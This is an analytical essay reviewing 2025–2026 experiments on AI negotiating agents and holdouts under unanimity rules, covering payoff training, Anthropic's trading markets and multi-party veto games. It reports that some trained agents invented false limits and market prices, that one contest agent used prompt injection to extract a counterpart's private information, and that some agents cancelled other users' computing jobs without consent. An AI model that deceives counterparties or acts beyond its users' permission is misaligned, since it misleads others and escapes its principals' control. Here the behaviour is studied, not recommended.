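A company that sells negotiating agents has an obvious reason to train them to get better deals. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of such training on a small language model. In the method, called SocialRL, the model bargains repeatedly and receives a score at the end of each negotiation. The score depends only on how good the outcome was for the model's side, not on how firm the model sounded. Over time, the model learns to repeat whatever led to high scores.

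Before training, the model negotiated poorly. In a game based on Craigslist advertisements, one buyer wanted to pay $209 for an item listed at $275. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid the full $275. After training, it opened at $150, moved to $165, rejected an offer of $250 and settled at $190.

The untrained model also revealed its private target price in 53% of its Craigslist messages. In Marketplace, another buying game, 62% of its opening messages revealed its budget or the most it could pay, and its first offer averaged 96% of that maximum. Training lowered its average first offer to 36% of the maximum and almost eliminated the disclosures.

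The trained buyer's language became firmer as its prices improved. In the Craigslist game, the share of its messages containing phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3%. A separate count of firm language across four games gives a higher figure for Craigslist, and also compares the model trained on payoffs with a version that had only learned to imitate examples of bargaining.

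| Game | Untrained | Trained to imitate examples | Trained on payoffs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Job interview: salary, holidays, position, workplace and company | 2% | 7% | 43% |
| Craigslist: price of one item | 3% | 3% | 23% |
| Camping supplies: food, water and firewood | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| Books, hats and balls | 2% | 23% | 2% |

Only some of these limits were real. A buyer with a private maximum can truthfully call it firm. In the camping game, though, players have only an order of priorities and a payoff for walking away. The trained model's stated requirement of at least two packages of food therefore presented a priority as a minimum, much as Pan's agents did with their users' wishes. The model also invented some of the market prices it cited in the Craigslist game, which supplied none. Hua and colleagues treat this bluffing as a flaw in the result.

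A similar experiment produced an even clearer false limit. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer with a budget of $56 for an item listed at $70. The untrained model opened at $50 and gave in as soon as the seller asked for $60. After training on payoffs, the model opened at $10, rose to $25 and then $30, and wrote "I can go no higher", although its budget allowed another $26. It bought the item for $30.

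Payoff training may not always make agents stubborn, as the last row of the table suggests. In the game with books, hats and balls, the model trained on payoffs used firm language no more often than the untrained one. It failed to reach a deal in 0.5% of negotiations, compared with 4.5% for the version trained to imitate examples. It had learned to reject poor splits and propose better ones without issuing ultimatums.

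The result for scheduling meetings was the opposite. The comparison model, trained in the Marketplace game, arranged a meeting in 92% of cases. Training on the calendar task itself lowered that share to 74%, but raised the share of cases in which the user got the best available time from 16% to 38%. The scoring helps explain this, because a meeting at the user's worst available time earned zero, the same as no meeting, so the agent lost nothing by refusing one. The other person's loss did not affect the score either.

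An agent that learns from its own payoffs will pick up whatever tactics work against the opponents it practises with. If they usually give way to a "final offer", it will learn to make one. It would learn the danger of incompatible demands only by practising in groups where several agents try the same tactic, but all six of Hua's environments had two parties.

Agents may become tougher negotiators without special training. On the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won 98.5% of the gain available to the buyer in Marketplace, up from 73% for GPT-5.2. The timid behaviour of a small untrained model is a poor guide to how the strongest current models will negotiate.

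### Agents that give too much away

Many models still err in the other direction. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 models on SovereignNegotiation-Bench, where simulated users need help with matters such as refunds, rent and medical bills. The other side follows a fixed script, so every model faces the same opponent.

Depending on the model, agents revealed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations and agreed to terms worse than that limit in 1% to 26%. When the other side used a pretext to ask for a private fact or the user's limit, they supplied it in 2% to 56% of cases. Even the best performer won an average of only 32% of the gain a careful agent could have secured.

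Sounding tough did not prevent these mistakes. In a dispute over an internet bill, one agent asked for $165 and threatened a formal complaint unless the company agreed to at least $145, the user's real limit. The company paid exactly $145. If the agent had presented the user's wish as a fixed limit, it would have given $165 as the minimum.

To measure the effect of such a disclosure, Liu inserted a sentence revealing the limit into the first message from two of the models. The added sentence reduced the user's gain by about 30% of the available gain in negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without it, and where the agent had not otherwise revealed the limit. The deal rate also fell, by 11 percentage points for one model and 18 for the other.

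An agent that reveals its owner's limit is bad at holding out, but giving too much away can also hurt an owner with a sincere objection. Some users in the test raised their minimum standards partway through, and 15% of the agreements that followed fell short of the new minimums. A landowner who discovers that moving will cost more than she thought could lose the protection of her veto if her agent keeps using her old minimum.

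Revealing a limit probably does less harm in talks between AI agents than these results suggest. The script offers exactly the revealed limit and never goes higher, whereas Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that language models often failed to take advantage of knowing the other side's limit. Liu tested only open-weight models, none larger than 120 billion parameters and most with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and stronger models may be better at keeping their limits secret.

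The test also gives some idea of how agents respond to someone else's false limit. When the other side invented a law or company policy that capped what it could offer, the agents were about as likely as before to reach an acceptable deal without breaking their instructions. Stonewalling was more effective, reducing the success rate by 9 percentage points across all its forms combined. In one form, a company called its offer final and falsely denied that anyone more senior could review the case. A neighbour's agent might therefore see past a bare claim of a fixed limit but struggle when the other side also ignores its arguments.

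Telling an agent to be more guarded can reduce leaks of confidential information, but it can also cause impasses. Liu instructed one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to treat the other side as an adversarial stranger and to protect every private fact and limit. The share of negotiations in which it disclosed confidential information fell from 54% to 35%, but the share that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. With a separate program that checked each binding step before the agent took it, 54% of negotiations still ended in a deal, and none of those deals was below the user's limit, though the program did nothing to stop the disclosures. For a landowner, such a check would preserve the protection her veto gives her while preventing few sales, whereas an instruction to trust nobody could turn her agent into a holdout even if she wanted to sell.

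## Whether tough agents get better deals: the MIT contest and Anthropic's markets

Owners have no reason to tell their agents to hold out unless they expect to gain by it. Several experiments have compared tough agents with milder ones, but they define toughness variously as a forceful manner, a high opening price or a refusal to lower the price, and these have different effects.

### What won the MIT contest

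In February 2025, researchers at MIT ran a contest in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then faced each other in a round robin of more than 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, the contest was inspired by tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. People submitted strategies to Axelrod for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The MIT scenarios ranged from a simple sale to contracts with several terms, such as a job offer or a lease.

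*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each agent's instructions emphasised warmth, meaning niceness towards the other side, and dominance, meaning assertiveness. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on each quality. The ratings were separate, so an agent could score high on both.

Warm agents reached more deals and did better overall. Dominant agents won more for themselves in the deals they reached, but dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes, so it did not reliably raise total earnings. Total earnings depend on how many deals an agent makes as well as its share of each, because an agent gains nothing from talks that fail.

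Whether ruthlessness pays therefore depends on what a failed deal costs. If the landowner's plot is worth 100 to her, she gains 30 by selling for 130 and 50 by selling for 150. Asking for 150 pays only if the chance of a sale stays above 60% of what it would be at 130. If the plot is worth 120 to her, the gains are 10 and 30, and the chance only has to stay above a third of what it would be at 130. If the plot is worth 100 but a failed sale would also leave her with legal bills of 30, the chance has to stay above 75%. An owner with a good fallback thus has more reason to give tough instructions than one who badly needs the sale.

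The contest does not prove that warmth itself made agents successful, because entrants chose their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also see warmth and dominance as complementary, which fits older theories that negotiators should be both cooperative and assertive.

Some agents used tactics that neither rating captures. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, describes an agent that tried to extract private information through prompt injection (planting instructions in text that another AI will read). If a landowner's agent could learn its neighbours' limits this way, it would not need to sound tough.

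### Aggressive instructions in a market for real goods

In Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's actual belongings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. One employee wanted to seem "nice and not a haggler", while another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

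Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees met to exchange goods for only one copy, and they did not learn which until they had rated the results of all four. The agents in that copy made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

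To compare aggressive instructions with milder ones, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for hard bargaining. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounted for almost all of the difference. None of the remaining effects was statistically significant. Anthropic published each estimate with a p-value, a measure of how easily chance could have produced the estimate, so readers can calculate an approximate 95% range.

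| Outcome | Estimated effect of aggressive instructions | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 percentage points | −8 to +18 |
| Price a seller receives, allowing for the seller's stated prices | +$0.95 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Price a buyer pays | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

These ranges are too wide to show that aggressive instructions make no difference. The median item sold for $12, so an extra $2.70 would be a worthwhile gain from one sentence of instructions. Adjusting for the stated prices may also hide part of the effect, because naming a high price is one way to be tough. But people with more valuable belongings also name higher prices, and the experiment cannot separate the two reasons.

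The evidence on models is stronger, because Anthropic assigned them at random in the two mixed markets. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Forty-four items sold through Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across all four markets, Anthropic estimates that having Opus earned a seller $2.68 more per item and saved a buyer $2.45. The top of the range for aggressive sellers is about as high as the $2.68 gain from Opus, so Project Deal alone cannot show that a better model is worth more to a seller than a tougher instruction.

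The sale of a lab-grown ruby suggests how the better model got higher prices. Haiku asked for $40 and let the buyer talk it down to $35. Opus asked for $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Opus started higher, but it also needed more than one interested buyer to get more than it asked for.

People with the weaker model hardly noticed their disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. On a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. If people cannot tell a good agent from a poor one, they may not learn which instructions work either. Some would then keep asking for toughness because it sounds effective, even if it earned them nothing.

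### Re-running the market with different instructions

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled follow-up. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with the others. They also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could compare what an agent got with what its user wanted.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. This removes a weakness of Project Deal, where people who asked for hard bargaining may also have differed in other ways. The model again affected the results more than the instructions did.

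凤凰网 reports that agents told to be tough and ruthless still did slightly better for their users. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their users ranked lower so that every agent could get one. This may have benefited the ruthless agents' users.

The same concession would have a different value in a land sale that needed everyone's consent. An owner who accepts 120 so that a stubborn neighbour can have 150 also secures her own gain of 20, which she would lose if the sale failed. Milder agents would therefore have a selfish reason to give way, which would make sending a ruthless agent against them more profitable.

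Project Swap's agents also often misjudged their users' preferences, a problem that neither a tough nor a mild instruction would solve. After the short conversation, an agent shown two of the ten books could tell which one its user preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their users, not because they traded badly. A landowner's agent with a written minimum price would have an easier task. But if the offer also included a later moving date or a smaller plot elsewhere, the agent might refuse a deal she would have welcomed, and her neighbours would think she was holding out.

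### Why it can still matter who writes the instructions

*Agentic Interactions* found a larger role for the user than Anthropic did. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked people to write instructions for buyers' and sellers' agents, then compared the agents' deals with those of people who negotiated directly in the same setting. The agents' deals varied at least as much as the deals people negotiated themselves.

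The researchers also paired each agent with a range of counterparts. Each agent's results still depended on who wrote its instructions, often more than on the information and code that all the agents shared. The writers' gender and personality helped predict the outcomes, although the agents had no access to either. Some of the patterns were the reverse of those in direct negotiation. Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue what its user wants.

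Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat in tension with this work. The results may differ partly because Claude interviewed the participants in Project Deal and used their answers to shape each agent's instructions, which probably evened out differences in people's skill at writing them. Anthropic also looked only at whether people had requested aggressive bargaining. Two people who both wanted a hard bargainer could have given very different instructions about when to concede, and the comparison would not show that difference.

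A wider spread of results matters more to a group with vetoes than to a market. Suppose the three landowners' agents demand an average of 120 each, and the buyer again offers 390 in total. If the demands vary independently in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, their total exceeds 390 in about 4% of attempted sales. With a standard deviation of 20, it exceeds 390 in about 19%. The average demand is the same in both cases, but one or two unusually high demands can stop the whole sale. In a market, an agent that demanded too much would usually lose only its own deal.

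### Opening high and then coming down

In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) publicised research on which of five leading AI models bargains best, without naming the models. The research, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues' *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), dates from April. The researchers had every model negotiate against every model, as buyer and as seller. Each side had a secret limit, and neither knew whether any price would suit both. The agents made binding offers through a command separate from their ordinary messages, so the researchers could measure exactly how far each side's offers moved.

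The most successful model opened far above its cost when selling and then conceded enough to close the sale. It won the largest share of the available gain and completed the most deals. Bergemann and colleagues reasonably found this notable, since one might expect a seller who asks for more to lose more sales.

Their explanation is that lowering the offer in steps lets a seller charge different buyers different prices. Suppose one buyer would pay up to 180 for an item and another up to 130, and the seller cannot tell them apart. Opening at 130 means earning less from the first buyer than the seller could, and refusing to go below 170 loses the second. A seller who opens at 200 and comes down gradually may sell to the first at 170 and to the second at 125. The high opening brings in more from the first buyer, but the seller makes the second sale only by being willing to concede.

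Very accommodating models did badly, especially as buyers. A cautious model that conceded quickly won the smallest share of the gain when buying. It also completed the fewest purchases, which is surprising because conceding should make agreement easier. A buyer that makes large concessions early may lead the seller to expect more, and then have nothing left to offer when it reaches its limit.

This is compatible with the MIT result because Bergemann and colleagues measured what agents offered, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues rated what people had told agents to be like. An agent can be friendly and still open with a high price, or be hostile and refuse to move from a modest one. Together, the two studies suggest that an agent should ask for a lot, stay pleasant and come down in time. They don't support preference hardening, because an agent that keeps to a false limit cannot make the final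 concessions.

Evidence from eBay supports the same conclusion. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study by Backus and colleagues of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, which found that more patient buyers got lower prices. They also describe software by Green and Plunkett, trained on past eBay negotiations, that outperformed people by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. That software did not use a language model, so the advantage of an aggressive opening does not depend on persuasive writing.

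In the Yale tournament, strong models won a similar share of the gain on cheap and expensive items, but weaker ones did well only on expensive items, where the gap between the two sides' limits was wider and mistakes mattered less. In a land sale, each additional owner who values her plot highly narrows that gap by using up part of what the buyer can pay. A weak agent might therefore be adequate for selling a single plot but cause an impasse when ten owners have to agree.

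Some impasses would remain even with excellent agents. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what the item is worth to them, no voluntary procedure can generally ensure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Each side has a reason to understate how much it would gain, so some worthwhile trades fail. An experiment on AI delegates should therefore compare their failures with those of people in the same situation, rather than with a world where every worthwhile trade happens.

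Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models from the Qwen3 family, and found that the training method determined how firm they became. The models first learned to imitate simulated negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gain but reduced the number of deals. They then practised against a fixed opponent and learned from a score, which restored the deals but gave up some of the extra gain. In the earlier SocialRL experiment, by contrast, training on payoffs had made a model's language firmer in most of its games. Bergemann and colleagues attribute their result to a scoring system that did not distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from accepting a bad one. A company could make its agents more or less likely to hold out by changing what it rewards in training, even if its customers' instructions stayed the same.

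### When nobody can go round a tough agent

None of these experiments gave one party a veto over a deal among several others, so applying their results to a unanimity rule is an inference. The option to leave a negotiation limits what a tough agent on the other side can gain. In Anthropic's markets, a buyer who met a stubborn seller could spend the money on something else, and a seller with several bidders could ignore a low offer.

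Suppose a buyer needs only one of the three plots and would pay up to 130 for it. An owner who demands 150 earns nothing, because he buys from a neighbour. If he needs all three plots and offers 390 in total, she can gain 50 by demanding 150, instead of 30 from an equal split, as long as both neighbours accept 120. The neighbours cannot replace her by asking for less, as players can under majority rule in Miettinen and Vanberg's model. Market results may therefore understate what toughness earns when everyone must agree.

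This argument applies less directly to the MIT contest and the Yale simulations. Their agents met in fixed pairs and could not switch partners during the talks, so each already had a veto over its own deal. But in a larger group, a holdout can spread its demand across more members. In a two-person deal, an extra 20 for one side comes entirely from the other. Among three owners it takes 10 from each neighbour, and among ten it takes about 2 from each, which is easier to accept than an impasse. A larger group also has more members who might try the same tactic, which makes it more dangerous if it spreads, even though a single holdout is easier to tolerate.

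The Vienna voting experiment gives some support for the inference, at least for people. Having a veto greatly reduced the losses from being greedy, but greed still did not benefit players on average. If AI agents behave similarly, market experiments would overstate the penalty for toughness, though a penalty may still exist.

A group's members may also have agents of very different quality. In Project Deal, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 per item from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, though the items were not necessarily the same. Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, told the Financial Times that good agents could give professional bargaining skill to people who can't afford a negotiator. She added that they could strengthen existing advantages if the people with the most resources use the best agents. Under a unanimity rule, an owner with a weak agent can still refuse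 a deal that would harm her, provided the agent respects her minimum, but her veto does much less to secure her a fair share of the gain.

Developers will partly determine whether users can get a ruthless agent. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests. According to 凤凰网, the company is also considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and has explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document could restrain an agent, but it could also help a holdout. An owner could write in a minimum of 150 and have her agent show the document to the neighbours, much as Schelling's buyer could point to the limit set by an absent board.

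## Three-party votes and trades among language models

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, gave language models a veto over a deal among several parties, which agents in the contests and markets lacked. A single model played three representatives through separate calls, and Ali instructed each one to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative asked for a particular plan. Another, the proposer, then chose one plan for all three to vote on. If anyone voted no, every group got its fallback.

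### A compromise that never reached the ballot

The main experiment consisted of 60 games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B. Each game had four options. One plan paid the proposer's group the most but left another group worse off than its fallback. Two compromises made all three groups better off, and the last option was the fallback itself. The representative whose group stood to lose made the request. These were the points at stake in one game:

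| Option | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compromise the requester asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposed plan would have given the requesting group 9 fewer points than its fallback. Its representative voted no, the other two voted yes, and everyone got the fallback. The proposer's group got 41 points, although it could have had 57 from a compromise that all three had reason to accept.

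The requesting representative had asked for a deal that would have helped everyone, and the proposer had kept it off the ballot. Someone who looked only at the votes would wrongly conclude that the representative had blocked the deal. Ali points out that neither the votes nor the final payoffs show whether a voter had already suggested a compromise. Similarly, if a landowner asks for a later handover and the buyer's final contract leaves this out, her neighbours may see only her refusal and take her for a holdout. To count holdouts, researchers therefore need to know what people asked for and what else the proposer could have offered, as well as how everyone voted.

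In all 60 games, the representative at risk asked for the compromise that gave its own group more. Ali ran each game with two copies of the proposer, which produced 120 offers. All 37 offers that helped everyone passed. The other 83 would have hurt the requesting group, and its representative vetoed every one. In the terms used here, these vetoes were sincere objections, and the deals failed because of what the proposer put to the vote.

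The requesters also did not insist on the compromise they had asked for. In 16 of the 37 successful games, the proposer chose the other compromise, which paid the requester's group less, and the requester accepted it every time.

### Helping the proposer count

Both copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received the number of groups that would gain from each plan, which raised agreements from 6 to 31 out of 60. In an earlier set of 60 games, where only one copy received both these counts and an extra reminder about the votes, agreements rose from 1 to 37.

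The improvement is large but started from a very low level. A proposer that picked one of the four options at random would have offered a compromise in about 30 games, and one that adopted the request would have done so in all 60. Without the counts, the model offered its own group's favourite plan 54 times out of 60, although it had all the figures to see that another group would lose. Its greedy demands also left its own group worse off. Cosentino and colleagues found a similar gap between what agents knew about the other side and how they used that knowledge.

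An experiment with six parties supports the view that proposals are a weak point. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 negotiate over a sports facility for up to 24 rounds. A deal needed to suit at least five parties, including two with a veto. An agent proposed a workable deal in 97% of the negotiations, but the final proposal was workable in only 76%. When every agent kept a running estimate of what the others wanted, the share of final proposals that were workable rose to 89%, and the share that suited all six parties rose from 37% to 62%. The researchers checked the last proposal against each party's payoffs instead of holding a vote, so no party could hold out at the end.

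### The same games under majority rule

Ali had earlier used GPT-4.1 agents to compare majority rule with unanimity. Twelve games contained a conflict of interest, and each offered eight plans, one of which was a compromise that helped everyone. The agents played each game under both rules and with two versions of the messages, giving 24 final votes under each rule. Fifteen offers passed under majority rule, each at one group's expense, and two passed under unanimity, both of which helped everyone.

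The veto therefore gave groups the protection that Buchanan and Tullock described, but it rarely led to a deal. If the 15 majority decisions had needed all three votes, the no votes already cast would have blocked every one. Across these games and six others without a conflict, the worst-off group received about 5 points more on a 0-to-100 scale under unanimity than under majority rule.

In the conflict games under unanimity, nobody suggested the compromise in any of the 24 counteroffers, and the proposer put it to a vote only twice. In the Qwen games, by contrast, the party at risk always asked for a compromise. Two groups of agents could therefore cast the same number of vetoes even though only one had tried to prevent them. People in the laboratory votes also reached fewer deals under unanimity, but they often refused offers above their fallback, which the Qwen agents never did.

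### Why a holdout could hardly appear

Ali's design gave the agents almost no reason to hold out. There was only one final offer, so a representative that refused a gain could not expect a better proposal later. The proposer knew everyone's payoffs, so inventing a loss was pointless. The requester in the Qwen games could name a plan but couldn't threaten to veto any other plan.

The rules also did not let one group give another points in return for its consent. In the game in the table, the rejected plan was worth 181 points in total, more than either compromise. If transfers had been allowed, the proposer could have given the requesting group 20 of its 77 points. The three groups would then have had 57, 53 and 71, all above their fallbacks. Without transfers, the games left out both the usual way to satisfy a sincere objector and the usual reward for a strategic one.

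The perfect voting record is also partly due to how Ali chose the model. A candidate had to answer at least 23 of 24 test questions correctly and reject all six losing offers on which its vote was decisive. Ali did not use a smaller Qwen model that got 22 right. In the games, each voter saw a direct comparison between the offer and its fallback. The experiment shows that a capable model can vote in its group's interest when that interest is plain, but it included no human principals who might have asked the model to bargain hard or raise a false objection.

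### Agents that can refuse and try again

The results look very different when agents have private scores, many rounds and instructions to be tough. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated over projects such as a network of delivery hubs. Each project raised five issues, each with four options. For up to 15 rounds, the agents took turns proposing a complete deal, which passed if four of the five agents supported it.

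One of the five was a planted blocker. No deal could match what it got if the talks failed, so it had a real reason to refuse, but it had to hide that reason behind plausible, feigned concerns. An all-but-one rule allows one refusal, and because the blocker could use it up, the other four often had to be unanimous. This rule removes the harm from binding demands in Miettinen and Vanberg's model, but it offers less protection when one member wants no deal at all.

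In the main version, two of the other agents were pragmatic deal-makers and two were hard bargainers. The researchers told the hard bargainers to ignore repeated offers and time pressure, and to reject any package that barely beat their fallback unless they had strong evidence that the others would concede no more. The table shows the results for four models that reasoned step by step before answering.

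| Model | Offers above their fallback that hard bargainers refused | Games that ended in a deal | Average rounds to a deal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81% | 41.5% | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 47.0% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58% | 94.5% | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47% | 95.5% | 5.5 |

Every game contained several deals that would have left all four ordinary parties better off, and those parties could have passed one without the blocker. The DeepSeek agents refused more than half of the offers that were better than their fallback, but still almost always reached a deal. Their refusals mainly delayed agreement, as in the land experiments where owners could bargain over several periods. The Grok and Gemini agents kept refusing, and more than half of their games ended in impasse as a result.

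The extra refusals did not make the deals more valuable for the group. When a game ended in a deal, the four ordinary parties gained an average of about 17 to 19 points each over their fallbacks, whichever model they used. The hard bargainers could still have taken a larger share, which this average would not show. The average also makes GPT-5.4 Mini's record look slightly better than it was, since some of its deals left a party below its fallback.

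Sarker and colleagues call every refusal of an offer above an agent's fallback a strategic holdout, and the agents' private reasoning often fits that description. One agent rejected a deal worth 77 points to hold out for one worth 92. But another voted no because it predicted that two other parties would reject the deal anyway. One of them accepted, so the agent's own vote defeated a deal worth more than its fallback. It refused because of a wrong forecast, much as some landowners refuse to sell because they expect too few of their neighbours to sell.

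A single vote of this kind often decided the outcome. The researchers also ran versions in which the agents rated how much they trusted one another after each game. In about 90% of the failed Gemini games with these ratings, and up to 48% of the failed Grok games, a proposal that suited all four ordinary parties lost because one hard bargainer voted with the blocker. In less than 1% of these cases, the hard bargainer recognised that its vote was decisive.

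The trust ratings partly help to distinguish honest refusals from obstruction. In one method, agents looked at whether a party accepted offers that met its stated conditions. A party got a negative mark if it raised a new obstacle without explanation after others had dealt with its first objection. With this method, Gemini and Grok agents gave the blocker the lowest rating in roughly nine out of ten assessments. Another method relied more on counting votes, including how often a party cast a decisive no. It worked very well for Grok agents, but Gemini agents rated an ordinary party below the blocker in about one comparison in ten. The researchers note that this count treats an honest refusal of a bad deal the same as obstruction.

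Identifying the blocker did not, by itself, produce significantly more deals. When Grok agents also got explicit advice on how to use the ratings, such as settling for an acceptable deal from a trusted party, their agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than in games without ratings. Gemini agents benefited much less. A person who holds out for money would probably be harder to spot than the planted blocker, because he eventually accepts a high enough offer and so looks like someone whose concern the group has met.

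These games show that language models can hold out persistently when told to, but not that a model with neutral instructions would do so, or would hold out more than a person. Ali's agents differed in their instructions, their information and the number of offers they could expect, so comparing the two experiments cannot show which difference mattered most. Repeating Ali's game over several rounds with private payoffs, and changing only the instructions, would help separate the effect of the instructions from the others.

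### Trading when one partner is enough

In the chip-trading game that Zhu and colleagues studied, people could use a delegate, but nobody had a veto. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* describes a version of the game in which players start with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player's private values for the other colours range from 10 cents to $1. On each of nine turns, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two answer privately, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them to trade.

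When the delegate was available, the 243 participants used it for 48.5% of their offers but only 26.4% of their replies to other people's offers. The gap was similar in the games with the adviser and the coach. Players who consulted the coach about a reply kept their original answer 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

So people were least willing to give up the decision most like a veto. If landowners behaved the same way, they might let an agent draft their demands but decide for themselves whether to refuse the final deal. The agent's demands would then be less binding, because the owner could still give way. She would also feel more of the discomfort of refusing, although the players in this experiment were anonymous and felt little of it.

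Players who used the delegate did not clearly gain at the others' expense. Players in the earlier human-only groups gained an average of 17.9% of the most their whole group could have gained. An equal split of that maximum would give each player about 33%. In the games with a delegate, players who used it for at least one offer gained 20.1%, and those who made all their own offers gained 21.8%. The average player gained 2.8 percentage points more with access to the delegate, but chance could explain a difference of that size.

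Zhu and colleagues also warn that people who declined the delegate may have been better traders to begin with. In games with the adviser, the other players received about as many good AI-assisted offers as in games with the delegate, yet those who made their own offers did no better than people in the human-only groups. Players could not tell whether an offer came from a person or a model. If they had known, they might have trusted the delegate's offers less.

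The earlier study of the same game shows that a refusal matters little when other trades remain possible. Its purpose-built statistical agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the others often refused, but the agents accepted any trade that left them better off. Groups of these agents realised 74% to 80% of the possible gains, compared with 54% to 69% for people and GPT-4o. A greedy offer that was refused wasted only one of nine turns, whereas in Ali's game it ended the negotiation.

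### One agent each, or one for everyone

Giving each person a separate agent can hurt a group even when no one has a veto. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams in which each user had their own agent against a single coordinator that served everyone. The 77 scenarios covered four tasks in which users' requests competed for something limited. In one, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing. In another, four developers needed the same machines to test their work before a software release. In a third, a clinic was fully booked, and urgent patients could get an appointment only if someone else moved. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in these tasks when the agents in a team could communicate.

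| Task | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

The fourth task involved shared food orders and travel bookings in which one user had a special request. Across the models tested, the coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

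Most of the problems that Paliskara and colleagues observed were more mundane than partisan agents fighting for their own users. As the number of teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, many Opus 5 agents booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the shared orders, other agents had almost always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived.

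Some agents put their own users first. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group than runs of the same scenario without it. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the shared orders. Such claims could serve as feigned objections in a negotiation, but the researchers did not establish that they caused the poor results.

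Better instructions closed the gap with the coordinator in the clinic task, even though every patient kept a separate agent. The researchers told the agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from relatives and other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In the software task, agents that knew the release manager's priorities also did better than the coordinator. Loyalty to separate users therefore cannot explain most of the loss in those two tasks. The coordinator resembled a shared mediator, but it also had the advantage of seeing every request from the start.

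A unanimity rule would prevent some of these failures, because nobody could place a group order until the others had agreed to it. The researchers tested a milder safeguard that made an agent read its messages before placing the order. When they reran failed Opus 5 orders, 73% kept the special request with this check, compared with 46% without it. A full veto would protect the request more firmly, but if the group counts silence as a refusal, an idle agent can block a deal as effectively as a holdout. With ten agents that each independently fail to reply 5% of the time, about 40% of deals would stall even if every owner wanted to agree.

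## Objections and employment claims written with chatbots in Britain

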